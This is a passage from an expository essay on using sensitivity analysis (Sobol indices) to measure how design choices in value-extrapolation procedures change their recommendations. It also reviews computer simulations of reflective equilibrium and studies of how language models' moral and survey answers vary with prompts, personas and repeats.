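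Sobol indices divide the variance of a result among the inputs. They take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol, and Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, describe them as the most widely used measures of this kind. Each choice point gets two indices. The first-order index measures its effect alone:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Y is the result, here B's score, and X is the choice point. E[Y | X] is the average of Y over all runs that share one setting of X. B's score averages 3 over the four runs with the intuitive prior and 7 over the four runs with the simple prior. These averages each lie 2 points from the overall mean of 5, so their variance is 4. Dividing by the total variance of 9 gives an index of 0.44 for the prior.

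The average is 4 under the harms framing and 6 under the benefits framing. The variance of these averages is 1 and the total variance is 9, so the first-order index for framing is 1/9, or 0.11. Solitary and group reflection both average 5, so the index for the idealization rule is 0.

Lo Piano and colleagues explain that an input's first-order index is the fraction by which the variance would shrink, on average, if someone could fix that input. This holds in the donor's runs, where fixing either prior leaves four runs and reduces the variance of B's score from 9 to 5, or by 44%.

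The three first-order indices add up to 0.56. The rest of the variance comes from an interaction, where the effect of one choice point depends on the setting of another. Group reflection lowers B's score by 4 under the intuitive prior and raises it by 4 under the simple prior. These effects cancel in the averages, so the rule has a first-order index of 0 even though switching it always changes the score.

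The total index includes interactions:

T = E[Var(Y | all other choice points)] / Var(Y)

The total index for the prior is the average variance within the four pairs of runs that differ only in the prior, divided by the total variance of 9. In the two pairs with solitary reflection, B's scores are 4 and 4, and 6 and 6, so the variance in each pair is 0. In the two pairs with group reflection, they are 0 and 8, and 2 and 10, so the variance in each pair is 16. The average is 8, which gives an index of 8/9, or 0.89. Switching the framing always changes B's score by 2, so the variance in every pair is 1 and the total index is 0.11. Switching the rule always changes the score by 4, so the variance in every pair is 4 and the total index is 0.44.

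The total index is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone settled every other choice point. Settling the framing and the rule would leave 89% of the variance in the donor's runs. This does not mean that the prior causes 89% of it alone. With three inputs, the full division is

1 = S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₂₃ + S₁₂₃

where S₁₂ is the share due to the interaction between inputs 1 and 2. The total index for input 1 is the sum of every term with a 1 in it. In the donor's case the only interaction is between the prior and the rule. Its share is 0.44, and it counts towards both of their total indices, so the three total indices add up to 1.44.

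A gap between a choice point's first-order and total indices shows that it interacts with other choice points, but doesn't show which ones. The designer can calculate the interaction terms, but their number grows fast. Ten choice points have 45 pairwise interactions, and the full decomposition of the variance has 1,023 terms. Analysts therefore usually report only these two indices for each choice point.

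### Larger ensembles

If there are too many combinations to run, the designer can estimate the indices from a sample. They draw two random lists of N procedures each. For each choice point, they copy the first list and replace only that choice point's settings with those in the second list. Half the average squared difference between the results of the first list and those of the altered copy estimates the numerator of the total index. With p choice points, this takes N(p + 2) runs, according to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026). Seven choice points and an N of 500 would take 4,500 runs, far more than the 648 combinations in the earlier table of choice points. But each extra choice point adds only N runs to the sample, while it at least doubles the number of combinations. Twenty choice points with two settings each have 1,048,576 combinations, and a sample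 with the same N would take 11,000 runs. Sampling can also take fewer runs when there are only a few choice points, if one of them has very many settings, such as the order of ten arguments.

Engineers usually vary numbers, such as a temperature, but most choices in an extrapolation procedure are between methods. Country rankings also depend on choices between methods, and *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed using both kinds of analysis to check how reliable such rankings are. The OECD handbook applies the idea to an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. It uses a random number, called a trigger, to choose the method for each step, such as how to fill in missing data or combine indicators into one score. Changing only how the indicators were combined moved South Korea between 5th and 16th place.

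One trigger selects which of 20 experts sets the weights, but it has no effect if another trigger has selected a weighting method that uses no experts. Extrapolation procedures also include choices that matter only when another choice is made a certain way. For example, a rule about who speaks first matters only in group reflection.

The division of variance also assumes that the designer can set each choice point independently. This fails when some combinations make no sense, such as giving the person full information while using a stopping rule that forbids them from learning too much. One remedy is to merge the two choice points into one whose settings are the permitted pairs. The designer then gets a single index for both and can't separate their contributions to the variance.

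### Which choice points change the recommendation

To find out which choices affect where her money goes, the donor needs another set of indices, because the indices for B's score measure only effects on that score. She can calculate the new set in the same way, giving each run a 1 if B comes first and a 0 if C does.

| Choice point | B's score: first-order | B's score: total | Whether B comes first: first-order | Whether B comes first: total |
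|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Framing | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Idealization rule | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.50 |

Framing accounts for little of the variance in B's score, but it matters as much as the prior for the recommendation. When the donor reflects alone, C wins under the harms framing and B wins under the benefits framing, whatever the prior. Framing shifts B's score by only 2 points, but with solitary reflection that raises it from 4 to 6, past C's 4.5. When she reflects in a group, only the prior affects which option wins.

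In language models, too, the influence of a choice depends on which output is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 repeats of each. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas a model produced. An estimate of how much variance the prompt explains is therefore incomplete without the output it refers to.

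### Changing one setting at a time

Many analysts skip these calculations and instead change one input at a time from a standard case. A designer who does this from run 1 of the donor's example sees no effect of the prior, although the prior's total index is 0.89.

Saltelli and colleagues give a geometric argument against changing one input at a time. The argument also appears in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If three inputs are the sides of a cube with the standard case at its centre, moving one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points it reaches lie inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, which fills about half of the cube's volume. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25% of the volume. The same problem arises with discrete settings. Ten choice points with two settings each have 1,024 combinations,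 and changing one at a time from a starting run covers 11 of them.

The method gives correct answers if the inputs do not interact. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and could establish such simple, linear behaviour in fewer than one model in ten. In the published version of the review, they concluded that 42% of the papers had not explored their inputs properly.

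They also discuss why analysts still change one input at a time. Analysts trust their standard case and do not want to move far from it, and when only one input has changed, they know what caused any difference in the result. A less innocent reason is that varying everything together may produce a range of results so wide that it embarrasses whoever ordered the analysis. The designer of an extrapolation procedure has a similar incentive, because a long list of contradictory conclusions makes the procedure look useless.

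One-at-a-time comparisons can still help explain a result. Comparing run 2 with run 6 shows the donor exactly how the prior affects the result in a group. But it is a mistake to treat a few comparisons from one starting point as a ranking of all the choice points.

### Separating noise from differences between procedures

The donor's example assumes that repeating a run gives the same scores. If a run contains any randomness, as it usually does when language models do the reasoning, two runs may differ even though their settings are identical. Repeats make it possible to split the variance in two:

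Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | settings]) + E[Var(Y | settings)]

The first term is the variance of the procedures' averages, and the second is the average variance among repeats of the same procedure. Suppose B's score has a variance of 2 when the donor repeats a run. The total variance is then 9 + 2 = 11, and noise accounts for 18% of it.

With only one run per procedure, the designer cannot make this split and will attribute the noise to the choice points. For example, even if the font of the instructions had no effect, pairs of runs that differ only in font would still have different scores, and half their average squared difference would be 2. The font would seem to have a total index of 2/11, or 0.18, which is more than the true index for framing. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how much small changes to a prompt affect language models, splits variance in the same way into question difficulty,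 the prompt and run-to-run variation. Its main results use only two parts, so it treats the prompt's share as an upper limit.

Simulation researchers sometimes treat the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, as one more input with its own sensitivity index. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity* (2023) describes this method for models of fractured rock. *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models* (2020) mentions another option, which is to calculate the entropy of the results from repeated runs at each combination of settings, then analyze how the settings affect that entropy. A designer could use this second method to find out whether group reflection increases what Yudkowsky calls spread, making the donor's conclusions less predictable even if their average stays the same.

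In experiments with language models, changing the settings often affects results more than repeating the same question does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that, for every model except one that got almost every question wrong, two answers to a factual question were more likely to differ in correctness when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. Researchers who only repeat one wording will therefore overestimate how reliable a model is. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) avoids this by combining three forms of each question with two orders of the possible actions and repeating each combination ten times, for 60 answers per scenario.

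Consistency across repeated runs is also a poor predictor of consistency under other changes. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer a 30-question moral survey while playing 100 different characters, with ten repeats of each question. The most consistent model varied about 33 times less between repeats than the least consistent ones. But this consistency had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how much a model's answers changed between characters. A value-extrapolation procedure that gives the same answer on every repeat may therefore still give a different one when its designer changes a setting.

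Whether variation counts as noise depends on the question. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested whether survey answers can reveal the cultural values of 12 language models. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation over repeats to the standard deviation over 30 versions of the instructions, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the differences between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, and the highest was 5.56. Nguyen and Ahmad count the effect of the instructions as noise because they want to locate each model on a map of cultures. In an extrapolation ensemble, the wording may be one of the choices deliberately varied, in which case its effect should be reported as a finding.

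Their study also shows how noise can appear to be absent when it isn't. Some models refused to answer certain questions, and the researchers recorded the variation there as undefined rather than zero, because repeated refusal is not a stable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no variation between repeats, but the researchers could not vary its random seed, so the true variation may be higher.

More repeats reduce only some kinds of uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates variation that averaging can shrink, such as differences between repeats or equivalent wordings, from the effects of deliberate choices, such as which model to use. Researchers should either average over several models or report how the result depends on the model chosen. When three language models judged whether answers were safe,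 the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance of the average rating, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using all three judges and three wordings would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost of a single judge and wording. Using the three judges with five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the single-judge cost.

Similarly, if the donor repeated run 1 a thousand times, she would learn that procedure's average recommendation precisely, but nothing about the simple prior. She would learn more by using most of those runs on other procedures.

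### Indices depend on the settings and their weights

The calculations so far give both priors equal weight. A designer who trusts intuitions more might give the intuitive prior a weight of 90%, or leave out the simple prior altogether. The scores in the eight runs stay the same, but the total indices change:

| Weight of the intuitive prior | Variance of B's score | Prior | Framing | Idealization rule |
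|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 6.44 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If one prior gets 90% of the weight, the idealization rule becomes more influential than the prior. The rule's first-order index also rises from 0 to 0.40, because the effects of group reflection under the two priors no longer cancel. At 100%, the prior's index is 0 only because the designer never varied it.

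Equal weights are not neutral either, since adding slight variants of one prior reduces the other prior's share of the total weight. In engineering, the weights represent how likely each value of an input is, and better measurements can correct them, but nobody can measure how likely it is that moral reasoning should favour simple principles. Here the weights represent how much credence the designer gives each setting, so a high sensitivity index for the prior depends on the designer's ensemble as well as on the donor.

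Conclusions also depend on the choice of test cases. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) measured how often language models changed a moral verdict when only the language of the story changed, and when only the language of their reasoning did. In one collection of cases, each change flipped 13.3% of Claude's verdicts. In another, changing the story's language flipped 17.1% and changing the reasoning language flipped 10.1%. Whether a designer concludes that the story's language matters more can therefore depend on which collection they use.

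The indices are still useful despite this dependence, because a designer can recalculate them for several sets of weights without any new runs. In the donor's example, the idealization rule has a total index of at least 0.44 in every row of the table, so a designer who wants to reduce the disagreement has reason to examine that rule whichever prior they trust.

### What a sensitivity report should contain

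So that readers can recalculate the indices, a report should list every choice point with its settings and weights, and give the reason for each combination the designer left out. For a small ensemble, it should print all the results, because a reader can learn more from them than from any index, as the donor could from her eight rows of scores.

The report should give the amount of variation before its causes because, as Saltelli and colleagues point out, an input's importance depends on the size of the variance it explains. The report should show how often each option ranks first and how much the donor would lose by following the wrong run. It can then give the first-order and total indices for both the scores and the recommendation, and list which setting changes reverse the recommendation.

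The report should also state how many times the designer repeated each run, how much the repeats differed, and how many runs failed or ended in a refusal. If the indices come from a sample of procedures, they need margins of error.

The designer should also show how far the indices depend on the ensemble. Besides trying other weights, they can drop one setting at a time and recalculate, as Messing did with the three safety judges. The share of variance related to the judges was 73% with all three and stayed between 68% and 83% whichever one Messing removed. For models that inform policy, Saltelli and colleagues recommend sensitivity auditing, in which the analyst checks whether anyone has widened or narrowed an input's range to get a more welcome result. An auditor of the donor's ensemble would ask who chose the two priors and whether that person had already seen which option each one favours.

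## What simulations of reflective equilibrium show

The donor's scores are invented, so her example shows how to measure disagreement between procedures but not how much to expect. Several philosophers have run real ensembles for reflective equilibrium on computers. Simulated people start with some judgments, look for principles that explain them, and adjust both until they fit together. These simulated people are far simpler than the donor, but a researcher can run thousands of them from known starting points and record where each one ends, which nobody can do with human beings.

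The simulations address an objection that critics of Rawls have made since the 1970s, that reflective equilibrium lets people keep the disagreements they started with. In its extreme form, the objection is that "anything goes", because a person with suitable starting judgments could use the method to justify any view.

### How the model works

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the method into rules that a computer can follow. A topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, with a fixed set of arguments that determine which sentences follow from which. Each simulated person, or agent, has commitments (the sentences they accept) and a theory (a set of sentences that serve as principles). The commitments may conflict indirectly, as Giovanni's beliefs about the drowning child did, but they can't include both a sentence and its negation. The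 theory must be fully consistent.

A weighted sum of three measures gives the agent's total score:

Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1. Account measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. Systematicity is higher for theories that derive many implications from few principles. Faithfulness measures how fully the agent has kept their initial commitments.

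Each measure equals 1 − x², where x is a shortfall:

- For account, x counts 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every implication on which the agent has no view. The model divides the sum by the number of sentences, not counting negations.
- For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus 1, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves. A theory with one principle therefore always scores 1.
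- For faithfulness, x counts 1 for every initial commitment that the agent has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences as before. New commitments cost nothing.

The agent first chooses the theory that gives the highest total score with the initial commitments, then keeps that theory and chooses the commitments that give the highest score. The agent alternates between these steps, breaking ties at random, until neither changes anything. The process always stops because the score never falls and there are finitely many combinations.

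An agent may stop before reaching the best combination of theory and commitments, because they never change both together. Beisbart and colleagues therefore reserve the term "full equilibrium" for a state in which no other combination scores higher and the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else.

### A trolley problem in four sentences

Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, used simulations of this model to defend reflective equilibrium against its critics. One of his examples takes four sentences from the literature on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes:

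1. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
2. A bystander may switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one worker instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.
4. A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and contradicts sentence 2. The agent initially accepts sentences 1, 2 and 3. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

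Suppose the agent considers sentence 4 as their theory. Sentence 4 contradicts one commitment, and the agent has no view yet on sentence 4 itself, so the shortfall in account is (1 + 0.3)/4 = 0.325 and account is 0.894. Systematicity is 1 because the theory has only one principle, and faithfulness is 1 because no commitment has changed. The total is 0.55 × 0.894 + 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.942.

The agent could instead use their three commitments as principles. This theory fits the commitments almost perfectly, with an account score of 0.994. But its systematicity is 0.75, because its three principles imply only four sentences (the three themselves and the negation of sentence 4), so its total is 0.909. No other theory scores higher than sentence 4, so the agent adopts it.

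Now the agent reconsiders their commitments. If they accept sentence 4 but still think the bystander may switch the trolley, they score 0.966. If they reverse that judgment, they lose a little faithfulness but gain a perfect account, and the score rises to 0.994, so they reverse it. No further adjustment improves the score, and the result is a full equilibrium.

### The weights as a choice point

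If the weights were 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, sentence 4 would score 0.926 as a theory and the three separate principles would score 0.946, so the same agent would keep all three judgments, reject sentence 4 and stop with a score of 0.95. The two runs start from the same judgments and use the same arguments, but they reach different conclusions about whether the bystander may switch the trolley.

Even with the new weights, accepting sentence 4 and reversing sentence 2 would score 0.994. The second agent never reaches that position because they would have to change their theory and their commitments at the same time. If the quality of the endpoint justifies a conclusion, they stopped too early, but if following the right steps is enough, they made no mistake. Beisbart and colleagues discuss both views and mostly judge the process by its results.

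Beisbart and colleagues used weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in their examples, which swaps Freivogel's weights for account and systematicity. Both sets of weights lead to the same answer in the trolley example. To see how often agents stop too early, they tried 500 random sets of starting commitments on a topic with seven sentences. The agent stopped at a state with the highest possible score in 95% of these runs, and 75% of those states were full equilibria. In 500 runs with random weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

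Two runs with the same settings can also differ. In one of the seven-sentence examples, two principles fit the starting commitments equally well but contradict each other, and the agent adopts one at random. This is an example of what Yudkowsky calls spread. Reversing a single starting commitment breaks the tie.

### Do separate agents reach the same equilibrium?

Freivogel tested convergence on 13,000 randomly generated topics. Each topic had seven sentences, which were only labels without content, and five to eight arguments connecting them. He gave each topic to two agents with different random commitments, making 26,000 setups, and followed every branch when a tie gave an agent more than one possible next step.

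In 13,621 of the setups, at least one branch reached a full equilibrium. In 10,440 of these there was only one full equilibrium to reach, so most agents who succeeded had a unique endpoint. Two agents working on the same topic agreed much less often:

| Pairs of agents | Number | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 13,000 | 100% |
| Both reach at least one full equilibrium | 3,940 | 30% |
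| Both reach exactly one | 2,444 | 19% |
| Both reach the same one | 648 | 5% |

Freivogel divides the 648 matches by the 2,444 pairs in which each agent has one full equilibrium, which gives 27%. He leaves out the other pairs because critics can't fairly blame reflective equilibrium for agents who never reached it. That is reasonable in a defence of the method, but someone who relies on an extrapolation procedure also needs to know how often it fails. Nearly half of the setups produced no full equilibrium, even though Freivogel had searched for weights that would produce many.

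Agents can end up with different commitments without contradicting each other, for example if one has a view on a question and the other has none. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Reflection raised the share of compatible pairs from 7% to 31%. Of the pairs that were compatible at the start, 83% stayed compatible, and 27% of the incompatible pairs became compatible.

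These figures overstate how much the agents converge. The model allows an agent's starting commitments to contradict each other indirectly, which makes that agent incompatible with everyone. Two agents may therefore become compatible by removing their own contradictions, without moving closer to each other. Freivogel also measured similarity sentence by sentence, which avoids this problem, and found only a slight increase.

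He attributes the gain in agreement mainly to systematicity. Few theories derive many implications from few principles, so agents who look for such theories can reach fewer end points. Fewer pairs ended up compatible when he lowered the weight of systematicity, and more did when he raised it. This supports his broader argument that theoretical virtues such as simplicity and scope keep reflective equilibrium from merely organizing prejudices.

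But it also means that a designer can produce agreement between people by giving simplicity a high weight. Carlsmith's point about simplicity implies that an idealizing subjectivist can't defend this choice by saying that simple theories are more likely to be true.

### Does anything go?

To test the extreme objection, Freivogel generated 30 more topics and tried every possible set of starting commitments on each. Each topic has seven sentences that an agent can accept, reject or leave open, which gives 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 starting positions, not counting the empty one. On the median topic, 870 of these positions reached a full equilibrium, but at only 22 different endpoints. The method therefore does not simply return whatever an agent puts in. Part of the reduction is built in, because an endpoint must be consistent and include everything it implies, and many starting positions fail one of these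 tests.

The result for individual sentences looks worse for the method. On all 30 topics, every sentence was accepted at some endpoint and its negation at another. The scoring rule makes this almost inevitable. If an agent starts with one sentence and everything it implies, and takes that sentence as its only principle, it scores perfectly on account, systematicity and faithfulness, so it has no reason to change its position. The same is true of an agent that starts with the negation and everything it implies.

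A designer who admits every consistent starting position will therefore find no sentence that holds in all runs. The endpoints a particular person could reach are usually more limited. Of 30,879 individual setups, only 8 had endpoints that together included every sentence and its negation. Freivogel concludes that the method can justify several views but not just any view. He adds that people who reach drastically different endpoints should treat the disagreement as a reason to keep reflecting. His agents can't do this because they never learn about each other.

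### Four versions of the model

The simulations so far vary the starting commitments, the arguments or the weights, but keep the model fixed. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) also varies the model, comparing four versions that differ in two ways. Some versions replace 1 − x² with 1 − x, since nobody had given a reason for squaring the shortfall. Some restrict the search so that agents can change only one sentence at a time, whereas the original agents consider every possible theory or set of commitments at each step.

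Squaring affects how an agent handles conflict. Suppose a theory contradicts four of the agent's initial commitments, and account and faithfulness have equal weight. In the original version, keeping all four commitments lowers account by 4² = 16 units, and reversing all four lowers faithfulness by 16 units. Reversing two and keeping two lowers each by only 2² = 4 units, for a total of 8, so the agent compromises.

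Without squaring, each conflict adds the same penalty however many there are, so even a tiny difference in weight decides all four cases the same way. Freivogel and Cacean proved a general version of this. In the linear versions, the best states always have commitments that match the theory exactly if account outweighs faithfulness, and always preserve every initial commitment if faithfulness outweighs account. The result also holds for the states where agents stop. They call the boundary between these two regions a tipping line.

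A designer who tested weights on only one side of the line would miss the change. An agent with weights of 0.31 for account and 0.29 for faithfulness gives up every judgment that conflicts with the theory, but swapping these nearly equal weights makes it give up none. Even on the same side of the line, the exact weights can affect which theory the agent adopts.

None of the four versions did best overall. Agents that searched all the options usually stopped at a state with the highest possible score. Agents that searched locally did so less often, and their results got worse as topics grew. However, the linear local version matched the wider searches when systematicity outweighed account. All four versions usually produced consistent commitments but rarely full equilibria. Freivogel and Cacean recommend choosing a version to suit the application. It is unclear which version suits value extrapolation,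 so the version is one more thing for an ensemble to vary.

### Reflecting on one case at a time

Beisbart and colleagues' simulated agents can see their whole topic from the start. Philosophers more often think of a new case, check it against a principle and then go on to the next. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) model this piecemeal process in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*.

In the simulations, each case has five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the share of features in which another case may differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. Excluding principles that accept every case or none, there are 128 possible principles, so two agents choosing at random would pick the same one less than 1% of the time.

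Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the decision. Agents never reconsider a case they have already decided. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose these rules to ensure that every agent reaches an equilibrium, so that any disagreement would be between agents.

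Even one conflict can make two agents disagree. Suppose cases have four features, and both agents start with YYYN as their central case and accept any case that differs from it in at most one feature. They then meet NYYY, which differs in two features but intuitively belongs. One agent moves the central case to NYYN and the other to YYYY. Both changes are minimal and include the new case, but the agents now disagree about 6 of the 16 possible cases, and each later conflict could make them diverge again.

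Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of ten agents who each reflected separately. When the agents had little in common, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. The starting principle mattered most. Averaged over the other settings, the best result for agents who started with different principles was worse than the worst result for agents who started with the same principle.

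Baumgaertner and Lassiter got reliably few equilibria only when they gave all ten agents the same starting principle, the same habits for resolving conflicts, the same ranking of features by importance, the same share of cases with intuitions and the same order of cases. Under those conditions, agents who mostly stuck to one way of resolving conflicts did well, while those who picked a way at random did worst. They consider it very unlikely that real people would have so much in common.

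Intuitions made agreement harder, because an agent with more intuitions meets more conflicts and so has more decisions to make. In some simulations the intuitions followed a pattern, so that agents had an intuition to accept a case only if it had a certain feature. This made agreement easier when very few cases came with an intuition, but the benefit disappeared once more than about 10% did. At the lowest setting, 2% of the 32 cases came with an intuition, which is one case or none, so agents who share a starting principle agree partly because they have almost nothing to decide.

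Agents who mostly changed their tolerance agreed more often than those who mostly changed their central case. But an agent who changes only the tolerance has just four principles to choose from, so the higher agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Some of these agents lowered their tolerance so far that they accepted no cases, not even the central one.

### Why the two groups draw different conclusions

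Freivogel regards his results as good news for reflective equilibrium, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter think that philosophers have underestimated how hard it is to reach a shared one. Much of the difference comes from the starting points against which they compare their results. Freivogel's agents begin with random and mostly incompatible views, and he asks whether reflection brings them closer together. In most of Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, the agents begin with the same principle, so reflection can only keep them together or drive them apart. Both findings could hold for the same process if it brought agents with incompatible views somewhat closer and separated agents who began in agreement.

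The rate of agreement also depends on the size of the group. Suppose a topic has four equally popular endpoints. Two agents will agree a quarter of the time, close to Freivogel's 27%. But ten agents will all agree only once in 262,144 times, and on average they will reach 3.8 of the four endpoints. Two researchers could therefore report very different rates of agreement on the same topic if they used groups of different sizes.

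The models also give agents different ways to change their minds. In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, an agent can overturn any number of earlier judgments to adopt a simpler theory. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents must respect every earlier decision and gain nothing from simplicity, so early accidents have lasting effects. Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against ranking the two models, because they describe different kinds of reflection. That is a reason to include both in an ensemble, since both are recognizable ways to reason and neither is obviously wrong.

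The two groups are also interested in convergence for different reasons. Freivogel asks whether the method can justify beliefs, and he thinks it can even if several views are justified. Baumgaertner and Lassiter ask whether a community could come to share one view. A designer who needs a single recommendation for the donor faces a problem closer to theirs.

### Agreeing on one conclusion

Rawls hoped that citizens with different moral doctrines would each find grounds in their own doctrine for the same conception of justice, and he called this an overlapping consensus. *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* (Lohse 2023) uses a local-search version of the Beisbart-Betz-Brun model to study when such a consensus would arise.

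Lohse's simulated citizens consider four moral doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgments and one conception of justice. They start with random everyday judgments and no view on the doctrines or on justice. Each doctrine may imply the conception of justice, contradict it, be unconnected to it or have one of two less natural relations to it. Lohse tried all 70 combinations of these links with many random sets of arguments and starting judgments, in 70,000 runs altogether.

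On average, 34.7% of runs ended with the citizen accepting the conception. The figure was 74.5% when all four doctrines implied the conception and zero when all four contradicted it. It was also zero when none of the doctrines had any connection to it. This follows from the design, because the conception had no links to the everyday judgments either, so a citizen had no reason to accept it. Lohse suggests adding political judgments that would support the conception directly, which might change that last result.

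The links also interacted strongly. When exactly two doctrines implied the conception, acceptance ranged from 1.7% to 97.9%, depending on how the other two related to it. An analyst who changed one link at a time from a single starting combination could easily misjudge that link's effect. The highest figure came from combinations in which rejecting a doctrine implies accepting the conception. Citizens usually reject more doctrines than they accept, so this kind of link has a strong effect, but Lohse could not think of a realistic example of it.

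The conception was part of the citizen's final theory in only 0.3% of runs, so citizens who accepted it nearly always did so without making it one of their principles. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that different procedures will recommend the same actions even if their principles differ. But the acceptance rate applies to individual citizens, not groups. If ten citizens each had an independent 74.5% chance of accepting the conception, all ten would accept it only about 5% of the time.

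### Larger topics and agents who talk to each other

All these simulations are tiny compared with real moral thinking. Freivogel and Cacean mention a philosopher's 25-sentence reconstruction of a well-known article on the trolley problem. An agent considering every possible set of commitments would have to compare about 850 billion at each step. Local search makes this manageable, but it can miss improvements that require changing several sentences at once, and its performance on large topics is unknown. Larger topics offer more chances for ties, so the share of agents with a unique endpoint would probably fall.

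Random topics may also misrepresent how much real people would agree. People who grew up in the same society share many judgments, which the random starting points leave out. But all agents in the Beisbart-Betz-Brun model accept the same arguments, while real people also disagree about what follows from what. Giovanni could insist that saving a drowning child is different from sending money abroad, while someone else thinks the two are morally alike. In the model, both would have to start with the same answer. It is hard to say which of these simplifications matters more.

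The models leave out other parts of reflection. Agents hold all their commitments equally firmly, so they can't favor a deep conviction over a passing opinion. They never come up with an idea outside the original list of sentences or features. None of the simulations compares full information with more time to think, so they show how reflective equilibrium depends on its own settings but not how it would differ from another idealization rule.

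The agents described so far reflect alone, but in later work they communicate. *Reflective Equilibrium: Conception, Formalization, Application* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes a second model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, in which agents tell their neighbours in a network how they classified each case. The neighbours treat this as a precedent, especially when their own principle and intuition conflict. The more connections the network had, the more likely the group was to converge on one principle.

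This confirms the suspicion in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's earlier paper that real communities reach agreement by influencing each other. But the agents pass on only their verdicts, without reasons. If the first agent to classify a case makes an odd choice, others may copy it. A designer who lets simulated people communicate should therefore expect more agreement and treat it as weaker evidence, since the runs are no longer independent.

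Brun and colleagues describe a different proposal, from the philosopher Folke Tersman, that people should stop using a moral judgment as a starting point once they learn that equally competent people reject it. This would remove many of the differences that lead people to conflicting endpoints. But Tersman concedes that a person with fewer starting judgments has less to constrain their reflection and is more likely to face several equally good equilibria.

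## What happens when language models do the moral reasoning

The simulated agents could only choose among prewritten sentences. A language model can read an ordinary argument, apply it to a new case and raise objections that no designer listed. It can also start from a real person's views in that person's own words. It could therefore carry out one run in an ensemble with reasoning much closer to real moral thinking than seven labelled sentences allow. But nobody can write down the rules it follows, so designers have to run experiments to learn how the settings they choose affect it.

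### How a language model could carry out a run

For the donor choosing between options A, B and C, an interviewer first records her considered judgments, the principles she accepts and how firmly she holds each. The designer gives the model this record and an idealization rule, such as "reason as she would after a year of careful thought", then presents a set of arguments one at a time. After each argument, the model revises the judgments and principles in the record and notes what changed. It stops when a full pass through the arguments changes nothing, then scores the three options. The designer can repeat the run with a different rule, argument order or model.

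*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy 2025) argues that companies already train language models in a way that resembles wide reflective equilibrium. The training text supplies raw judgments, people filter them, and written principles guide further corrections. However, the principles usually stay fixed while the model's judgments change. A run for the donor would also have to revise the principles to fit the judgments, or it would only enforce the principles she started with.

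### Whose views does the model report?

The donor learns little from a run if the model ignores her record and reports what a typical person would conclude. Current methods for simulating individuals mostly predict what they prefer now. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), for example, describes a method for predicting which of two chatbot replies a particular evaluator would prefer. The method gives a model the evaluator's earlier judgments, the reasons for them, and records of how the evaluator used the interface. The model first predicts whether the evaluator has a preference, and then which reply they prefer. Researchers can check such a prediction by asking the evaluator, but they can't ask the donor what she would think after a year of reflection.

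Giving a model more detail about a person does not always help it simulate that person. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), a study of preferences about designs, a model gave remarkably similar answers whether it played a generic character or one with the demographics and personality of a real participant. Even when its preferences matched the participants', its reasons differed from theirs, and many of its reasons read like general guidelines. If this happened in value extrapolation, the model might reach almost the same conclusions for a hundred donors with different histories, and a designer could mistake this for convergence.

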